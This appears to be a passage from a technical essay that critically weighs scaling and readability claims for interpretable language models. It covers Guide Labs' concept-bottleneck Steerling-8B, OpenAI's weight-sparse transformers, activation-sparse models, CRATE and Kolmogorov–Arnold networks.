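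The concept layer comes at the very end, between the main network and the step that scores possible tokens. At that point the network has summed up the text in a vector h of 4,096 numbers, which the concept layer splits into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Each concept has its own direction, also 4,096 numbers. The known part k adds up the directions of the named concepts, each weighted by how active it is. The unknown part u does the same for 101,196 further concepts that training discovers and nobody has named. The residual ε is whatever remains. Because the final step is linear, the score of a token y splits in the same way, with W_y as that token's weights:

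score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

When someone asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the named concepts that contributed most to one passage of the model's answer included "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". A reader can see from these what the passage is about, but not how the model concluded that the plan was risky, because that happened in the opaque network below the concepts. Guide Labs says it does not claim that the whole model is understandable.

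The split is exact because ε is defined as h − k − u. The three parts therefore add up to the original vector, and the final step receives the same numbers as it would without the split. This would be true even if the concepts had random names, so exactness doesn't show that the names are right. The parts get their meaning only from training, which penalises wrong concept scores, randomly drops the residual so that the model relies on it less, and often replaces the predicted concepts with the annotated ones to limit leakage. In the final stage of training, the model also keeps only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones for each token, so a single token's score can involve up to 160 concepts, most of them unnamed.

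The side channel is so wide that there is little reason to expect a higher floor. But Guide Labs found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse without the residual. Its score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, where guessing would score 25%. Its loss also stayed well above that of the version with the residual. The model still had all its unnamed concepts, so a bottleneck with only named concepts would probably do even worse. Guide Labs kept the residual, partly because it did not know how the penalty would grow with scale.

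### The price of the concept layer

Guide Labs compared four families of models. Two predict text one token at a time from left to right, and two are diffusion models like Steerling-8B, which learn to fill in hidden tokens. One family of each type has the concept layer. The plain families had four compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, and the concept families had four from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰. At each budget, the company trained several sizes of model and estimated the lowest loss it could reach. The August version of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports these fits:

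| Model family | Exponent γ | Fitted floor | 90% interval for the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right, plain | 0.060 | 1.86 | 1.52–1.93 |
| Left to right, with concepts | 0.070 | 1.19 | 0.49–1.59 |
| Diffusion, plain | 0.053 | 2.66 | 1.95–2.84 |
| Diffusion, with concepts | 0.072 | 1.94 | 0.14–2.47 |

The exponents come from fitting the total loss without a floor, and the floors come from a separate fit. Losses are comparable only within each model type, because the diffusion loss is an estimate of an upper bound.

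Guide Labs' earlier post, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, called the penalty for interpretability a "fixed tax", and the company's June summary describes curves with the same slope and a small constant gap. The fitted exponents do not support that description, because the concept models have the larger exponent in both pairs and the 90% intervals do not overlap. Suppose the left-to-right concept model had a 5% higher loss at 10¹⁹ operations. With an exponent of 0.070 for the concept model and 0.060 for its counterpart, the gap would shrink to 2.6% at 10²⁰ and vanish at about 1.3 × 10²¹. The technical report describes a fixed shift in the exponents, which is different from a constant gap in the loss.

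The faster improvement is probably an artefact. Every model has the same number of concepts, so the concept layer's share of the parameters falls from 89% at the smallest size to about 4% in Steerling-8B. By the report's formula for counting operations, its share of the compute also falls, from roughly two-thirds at the smallest size to about 9% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This overhead holds back small concept models the most, which makes their curve steeper. Guide Labs gives the same explanation. The same effect could also account for the lower fitted floors, since splitting a vector into parts gives a network no new information about the next token.

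Comparing the lowest losses at equal compute would be more informative than comparing the exponents. The company says the concept models do slightly worse at each budget. But the report plots these losses without listing them, and the two groups share only three budgets (10¹⁹, 3 × 10¹⁹ and roughly 10²⁰). No plain model matches the compute of the largest concept models. With an exponent of 0.06, the concept models would need about 18% more compute to close even a 1% gap in loss.

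These runs are good evidence that the penalty doesn't grow quickly between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations. They can't establish that it is constant, because the shrinking overhead of the concept layer could hide slow growth in another part of the penalty, such as the part that comes from forcing the network's internal state to line up with the labels. Fitting only models in which the concept layer is a small part of the total would help separate the two effects.

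### Eight billion parameters without a twin

Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations to train, about 250 times as many as the largest scaling run. The fit with a floor predicted a loss of 2.61, and the model reached 2.72. This gap of 0.11 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) means the model assigned the correct token roughly 10% less probability, on average, than the fit predicted. A fit without a floor missed by 0.47 nats.

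Making up the difference would take about 2.5 times as much compute if the floor is 1.94 and the reducible loss falls with an exponent of about 1/6, the value that Liu and Gore give for current language models. This is only a rough estimate because the floor is so uncertain.

The forecast compares Steerling-8B with smaller versions of itself, so it shows that the loss is fairly predictable but not what the concepts cost. Measuring that would require an opaque twin as a matched baseline, and Guide Labs does not report one. It compares Steerling-8B with other developers' models instead:

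| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling-8B | Average of all seven tests | Average without the two mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 71.1 |

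The other six models average 57.8, and Steerling-8B is about 11% below that, close to the "within 10%" that the company reports. The company also says Steerling-8B is ahead of models trained at comparable budgets. It is ahead of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but LLaDA, another diffusion model, is ten points ahead of it. Steerling-8B leads LLaMA2 and DeepSeek because of arithmetic word problems, where it scores 44.4 and they score 13.1 and 17.4. Without the two mathematics tests, it ranks last of the seven models.

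Training choices unrelated to concepts both raised and lowered scores substantially. In the main training run, Guide Labs hid more and more of the text as training went on. It blames this schedule for a drop of about a quarter from the model's peak score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. A final stage with a gentler schedule and more mathematics and code then raised MMLU from 29.8 to 46.4 and the arithmetic score from 14.0 to 44.4. Changes this large could easily hide any loss in performance from the concept layer, so the benchmarks show that such a model can be useful at eight billion parameters but don't provide an estimate of that loss.

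### Do larger concept models become easier to read?

Guide Labs also claims that its models become more interpretable as they grow, unlike the ordinary vision models that did not become easier to read with scale. It tracked four measures: the error in detecting the named concepts, the statistical overlap between the named and unnamed parts, concept contribution, and label alignment. Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts instead of the residual. For label alignment, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the tokens that each concept promotes most match its name.

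All four measures improved with compute in both concept families. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) also separated the effects of model size and data. Larger models detected concepts better and had less overlap between the two parts, while more data mainly improved label alignment, so no single split of a compute budget between model size and data is best for all four measures.

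The next table compares Steerling-8B with two forecasts from the small models, one based on total compute and one on size and data separately.

| Measure | Better if | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and data | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection error | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of named and unnamed parts | lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
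| Label alignment | higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs's claim that the overlap was better than predicted is true only of the first forecast. The overlap was about two and a half times as high as the second forecast, which comes from a fit that explains much more of the variation among the small models. In this fit, concept contribution for the diffusion models levels off near 0.86 instead of rising towards 1, as it does in the fit to compute alone.

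The measures did not improve steadily during Steerling-8B's own training either. Overlap stayed low for most of the main run and then rose sharply in the final third, while label alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and then declined. The company attributes the rise in overlap to its training schedules and reduced it in the final stage, so this may be a fixable mistake. But the company also notes that the effect had not appeared in small tests, so small models did not reveal every readability problem that could arise at scale.

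Concept contribution sounds like the most important of the four, but it is also the easiest to misread. Its formula is

(|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The contribution figure counts named and unnamed concepts equally. A model whose named concepts supplied 0.776 and unnamed ones 0.100 would have a contribution of 0.876, and so would a model with those two numbers swapped, although the first would be far more readable. The report gives no separate figure for the named share. One of its experiments suggests that the unnamed share matters, because compressing only the unnamed concepts in a smaller model lowered the contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80, while label alignment stayed the same.

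Taking absolute values can also inflate the concepts' calculated contribution. If the named part adds 3 to a token's score, the unnamed part subtracts 3 and the residual adds 1, the calculated contribution is 6/7, or about 0.86. But the two concept parts cancel, so the token's final score equals the residual.

Label alignment does concern the named concepts, and it is more convincing because the main training loss does not directly reward it. The score of 3.77 is slightly below the rating for "mostly" representing the concept. However, the language model that judged alignment had also named the concepts, so its scores may be biased in favor of its own labels. The measure also covers only which words a concept promotes. A concept could promote the right words yet activate in the wrong passages, or carry leaked information when active.

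### What the human raters saw

One study used people to test the list of concepts. For each of 100 concepts, Guide Labs collected the words that occurred unusually often in passages with that label. Nine people saw only these words, named them, and rated how clearly they formed a single idea. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27%, and noise in 17%.

In the second phase, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who or what had written them. The language model is evidently good at naming groups of words. Its names averaged 3.98 out of 5, while names written by other participants averaged 3.50 and names borrowed from similar concepts averaged between 2.08 and 2.72.

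Nobody in the study looked at Steerling-8B. The word lists came from annotated text, so they would have been the same if the company had never trained the model. The study supports the names in the dictionary, but the evidence that a unit's behavior matches its name comes from automated measures. The study also did not compare models of different sizes, so the claim that larger models are easier for people to understand has not been tested directly with people.

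### Steering and outside tests

A pseudonymous commenter in the forum thread *Steerling-8B* objected that a model trained to match labelled concepts could look interpretable even if those concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. Steering tests part of this objection. Guide Labs adds a concept's direction to the network's internal state while the network generates text. A language model then rates, from 0 to 2, how strongly the concept appears in the text and how well the text reads.

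| Method, after the main training run | Concept appears | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Adding the concept's direction | 1.07 | 0.97 |

The directions clearly affect what the model writes, though an ordinary prompt worked almost as well and produced better text. Roughly a third of the concepts tested never became active however strongly the researchers steered toward them, a problem they associate with rarer concepts. They then trained the model to respond to steering, which raised the two scores to 1.25 and 1.06. The need for this extra training suggests that a named unit in the final layer does not automatically let people control the network below it. Steering also starts in the layers below the concept layer, so it shows that a direction can influence the text but not that the concept caused any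 particular answer.

Independent evidence is scarce. Guide Labs' public software runs the model but omits the training code, so other researchers can't easily repeat the scaling study. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes one independent test, in which researchers overwrote Steerling-8B's concept activations with chosen values and tried other methods on Qwen 2.5, an ordinary language model. The paper's full title includes its conclusion that mechanistic methods "cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations".

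That counts against the company's promise of control more than its claim of readability, because a concept can correctly describe part of a computation and still be a poor way to change the result. The list of concepts may also have been a poor fit for the task, since the paper describes all 33,732 as medical but Guide Labs classifies only about 8% of them under medicine.

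## Language models with few or readable connections

Most of Steerling-8B's computation happens in an opaque network below the named concepts. Other designs are meant to make that part readable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes language models from OpenAI in which nearly every weight is zero. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, each neuron has thousands of connections, so the network can spread one concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts. A network whose neurons have only a handful of connections is much less able to do this.

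### Training with few weights

The models learn to predict Python code. After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Training starts with every weight in use, and the number kept then falls gradually, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains.

Even these models have too many connections for a person to read at once, so Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks and looked for the part of the model that performs each one. In each task, the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. A pruning program then switches off as many parts of the network as it can while keeping the task loss at 0.15, where the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. The program switches off a part by freezing it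 at its average value over the training text. The remaining parts and the nonzero weights between them form a circuit.

### How a circuit closes a quotation mark

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. Suppose the input is `print("hello` and the model has to close the string. In the first layer, two neurons respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has started. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single mark.

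The second step happens in an attention head, which moves information from earlier tokens to the last one. The head multiplies a number from the last token (the query) by a number from each earlier token (the key) to get a score. It converts the scores into shares with a softmax, then uses the shares to take a weighted average of a third number from each earlier token (the value). In this circuit the query is constant, the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value.

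With invented numbers, suppose the opening mark scores 6 and each of 20 other tokens scores 0. The opening mark's share is then

e⁶/(e⁶ + 20) ≈ 0.95

If a double mark has a value of +1, a single mark −1, and all other tokens 0, the head outputs about +0.95 for a double mark or −0.95 for a single one. The final step uses the sign to choose which mark to write.

A second circuit closes nested lists by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. Two open brackets average 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.05 over forty. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the full model to treat a long nested list as a flat one, and it did. This correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence that they understood the circuit than a diagram would be. Dense models of similar ability also treated long nested lists as flat.

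However, these examples are favourable, because the researchers chose three circuits that looked simple. They interpreted the circuits by hand and spent about a day on each. The task uses nine of the 41 connections between the quotation circuit's main components and the rest of the network. Some parts of the circuit also respond to other things elsewhere in the training text.

### Which kinds of scale help

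Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with a similar loss on Python code. Removing more weights from a model of a given size shrank its circuits further but raised its loss. When Gao and colleagues enlarged the network and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the loss fell and the circuits shrank. The larger network has more possible places for the same number of connections, and fewer connections per neuron.

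Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger and so harder to read, which would not have been visible from the loss alone. The researchers also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even on optimistic assumptions, they expect the circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be so large that people may need automated help to understand them.

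### Does the circuit show what the model does?

The sparse weights are part of the model, but pruning is a post-hoc method. It may bring back the fidelity gap, because a pruned network could reach the right answer differently from the full one.

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tested this on models trained on short stories. The finding of smaller circuits replicated clearly on two tasks and weakly on a third. Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the word after a male name should be "is" and the word after a female name should be "when". The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of matching pronouns to names needed about 10 parts.

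Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could predict the right pronoun from the second name alone. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they were relying on the second name and did not reproduce the full model's computation.

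Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. The experiments also set switched-off parts to zero, and Drori later suspected that setting them to their average values, as OpenAI's team had done, would have given more faithful circuits. The circuits in these experiments had about 100 parts, even for matching a pronoun to a name. OpenAI's team also ran the reverse check. Deleting a circuit from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task. This shows that the model needs those parts, but a necessary part can still play a different role once the parts around it are removed.

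### One weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing a task or a circuit. They set a single weight to zero, recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. One rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

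To score a rule, they kept the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not. Suppose removing the weight entirely raises the loss by 10 units. If keeping it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 1 unit, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If keeping it only in the other places leaves an increase of 8, those places recover 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. To pass, a rule had to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all positions. The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose rules passed reliably on ten new samples of text.

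| Model | Connections | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Python model | sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model | sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori's story model, same architecture | dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, trained on general text | dense | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the best comparison because they share an architecture and training data. They have the same total size but differ in ability and in the number of nonzero weights.

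The percentages are rough, since using a different language model to write the rules changed some results by up to 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. Most rules only name a word or part of a word, so they can't describe a weight that matters whenever the text refers to a person, for example. The shares are therefore a lower bound on what a better method might find. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. Even in the most readable model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule.

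### Hardware costs and the cost of readability

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. If loss falls with compute at Liu and Gore's exponent of 1/6, the sparse model's reducible loss would be 2.2 to 3.2 times as high at equal compute. The estimate is a single range, not broken down by scale, so we can't tell from it whether the multiplier grows as models get larger.

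Much of this inefficiency comes from the chips. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion in all its other units. Scattered nonzero weights do not form solid blocks, so the software must either multiply blocks that are almost entirely zeros or use the other units, which are 16 times slower. Using the slower units should in principle take less time once fewer than one weight in 16 is nonzero, but OpenAI's team found that it did so only when fewer than one in 100 was.

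The researchers could not use this shortcut in training without redesigning their methods, because training calculates an update for every weight, including the zeros, to find out which should be nonzero. A chip designed for sparse networks would still need wiring to carry any weight to the right arithmetic unit, and that wiring would leave less space for arithmetic. For these reasons, the researchers think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the abilities of the best dense models.

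Their argument attributes the slowness to scattered weights, so it applies equally to a sparse network that nobody could interpret. The loss due to readability itself is what remains after counting only useful multiplications. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 99.9% of the multiplications in a matrix are by zero, so a large part of the estimated multiplier of 100 to 1,000 could be waste. Some of the rest comes from training problems, such as neurons that stop responding to anything. Better chips and training methods could reduce both, but they could not recover accuracy that the model loses because it has too few connections. The estimate does not separate that loss from the waste.

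### Bridges to dense models

In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the project's researchers calls training a separate readable model "a downside of our approach", but accepts it because it makes the circuits so clean. The researcher would also like to use sparse models to understand existing dense ones.

The researchers start with a trained dense model and train a sparse one with the same number of layers alongside it. They connect the two with bridges, which are small learned translators. Before each attention step and each layer of neurons, one half of a bridge converts the dense model's internal state into the sparse model's, and the other half converts in the opposite direction. Training rewards accurate translation. The researchers also run mixed models, which begin in one network and switch to the other partway through, and train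 them to make the same predictions as the original dense model.

In one test, Gao and colleagues gave a four-layer dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They found the channel for the type of mark in the sparse model, calculated the change that would turn "double" into "single", and used the bridge to apply this change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In a similar test, they tried to make the model write a colon where it should start a new line, but this worked less well.

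The sparse network is a second model trained to imitate the dense one, so a bridge explains the dense model only post hoc and does not make it interpretable by design. Its advantage over a sparse autoencoder is that the connections between its features are also readable. To save compute, the researchers suggest training bridged models only on a narrow and important kind of behaviour, such as deception, but they have not yet shown that this works.

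### Few active neurons

Limiting how many neurons are active is easier for current chips than removing scattered weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, gave small language models very wide layers of neurons but let only the few most active ones pass on their values. They trained 35 models on simple children's stories, with different widths and limits, and fitted

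L = 1.696·M^(−0.038)·K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of each layer relative to the model's internal state and K is the number of neurons allowed to be active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss, but making the layers about 2.3 times as wide makes up for it. The formula covers one small type of model and has no floor, so it is a weak guide to large ones. Width also has a limit. In the widest model with eight active neurons per layer, 23% of the neurons were almost never active.

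The readability test had a language model describe each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. Random guessing would score 50%. The model with eight active neurons per layer scored 87%, and a dense model with the same loss scored 61%. The readable model's layers were eight times as wide as the dense model's, so they need up to eight times as much arithmetic. That is far less than 100 to 1,000 times as much, but the comparison comes from five-layer models that write children's stories.

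Korznikov and colleagues extracted circuits for 15 more prompts. For 14 of them, 50 neurons or fewer reproduced the model's prediction almost fully, and the median was 12. The researchers set all other neurons to zero. Drori came to distrust this method, so these circuits need the same checks for faithfulness. These models use ordinary attention layers, so part of their computation remains unreadable.

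Dense models may also be a stronger baseline for readability than these scores suggest. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that an ordinary model's neurons can describe its computation as sparsely as the features from a sparse autoencoder. This weakens the assumption that ordinary neurons are useless for tracing circuits, although a sparse description can still be hard to understand.

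### Layers derived from an objective

CRATE, a "white-box" transformer, is readable in a different sense, because each layer is derived as a step towards a stated goal for the internal representation. The representation should be easy to compress into a few simple groups that stay distinct, and most of its values should be zero. In each layer, an attention step compresses the representation, and a second step makes it sparse by subtracting a threshold and setting negative results to zero. With a threshold of 0.25, the values 0.9, 0.2 and −0.3 become 0.65, 0 and 0.

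A person can therefore state the purpose of every operation, which nobody can do for an ordinary transformer. But the layers still learn their features in training, and the derivation does not explain what any of those features means.

*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (Bai and Ma, 2024) compared CRATE with GPT-2 on the same text, using models of one to 12 layers. CRATE had a higher loss, though at 12 layers it also had fewer parameters (81 million, compared with GPT-2's 124 million). Its neurons were easier to describe at every size except the smallest. The next table gives CRATE's lead over GPT-2 on three automated scores of how well a written description predicts a neuron's activity.

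| Layers | Top and random passages | Random passages only | Short passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 |

The improvement shrank by all three measures as the models grew from three layers to 12, and by two of them it had almost disappeared. Bai and Ma nonetheless say it holds regardless of model size.

The original CRATE's accuracy also improved little with size. On ImageNet, a standard image classification test, it rose only from 70.8% for the base model to 71.3% for the large one. *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) fixed much of this with a new version, CRATE-α, scaled to about 527 million parameters. The base CRATE-α reached 81.2%, compared with 84.0% for an ordinary vision transformer in earlier work, so it made about 18% more errors. The large CRATE-α, which used finer image patches,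 reached 85.1%.

Yang and colleagues made three changes to the sparse step: a larger set of features, separate matrices for reading and writing them, and a shortcut that adds the step's input to its output. Together, these raised accuracy by eight points in a test with coarser patches. The changes may preserve the mathematical interpretation, as the researchers maintain, but an ordinary transformer layer has all three, so the model caught up partly by becoming more like an opaque one. On text, a CRATE-α model with 120 million parameters had a loss of 3.14, compared with 2.85 for GPT-2. With an exponent of 1/6 and the floor of 1.7 from the earlier example, that is a compute multiplier of about four. The researchers stopped the CRATE-α run at 55% of the planned training, and finishing it would probably have narrowed the gap.

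| Design | What a person can read | Largest scale | Gap to a dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Single connections in small circuits | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
| Few active neurons | The meaning of most neurons | Five layers, children's stories | Layers eight times as wide |
| CRATE-α, text | The purpose of each step | 120 million parameters | Loss of 3.14 against 2.85 |
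| CRATE-α, images | The purpose of each step | 527 million parameters | 18.8% errors against 16.0%, base size |

The most readable design in the table also has the largest gap from a dense model. None of these comparisons includes fitted scaling curves for both the readable and the dense model, so the gaps could stay constant or widen with scale.

### Claims about better scaling

*Prototype Transformer*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports good scaling with both model size and data compared with baselines, though this is a weaker claim than a measured scaling exponent. The model replaces attention with learned vectors called prototypes, which collect information as the model reads. Some prototypes come to represent nameable concepts, such as "woman", without any labels. Doubling the length of a text doubles the computation for the prototype step but quadruples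 it for standard attention, so a more readable design need not be slower.

The developers of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, did claim a better exponent. An ordinary network has a number on each connection and a fixed curve in each neuron. A KAN puts a learned curve on each connection and only adds up the results. In its basic form, it computes

f(x) = Σ_q Φ_q(Σ_p φ_(q,p)(x_p))

where each φ and Φ is a curve that a person can plot. With n inputs there are n(2n + 1) inner curves and 2n + 1 outer ones. Ten inputs therefore need 231 plots, and a reader also has to follow how the inner curves combine before the outer ones act on them.

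Each curve in a KAN consists of short cubic pieces, and with G pieces its error falls as G^(−4). The number of parameters N grows in proportion to G, so the network's error should fall as N^(−4), however many inputs it has. In Sharma and Kaplan's account of ordinary networks, the exponent gets worse as the data's dimension rises. The argument that KANs have a better exponent holds only if a few smooth curves can represent the target function. A theorem guarantees that suitable curves exist for any continuous function, but they may be far too jagged for cubic pieces to fit.

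That condition is plausible for a short physical formula but doubtful for language. An ACL survey by Gao and colleagues, with a different lead author from the weight-sparse study, cites a 2025 critical assessment by Hou and colleagues, which found that KANs are slow and unstable to train and often do worse than ordinary networks as the model or the number of inputs grows. If the better exponent held in general, larger KANs should have gained on ordinary networks.
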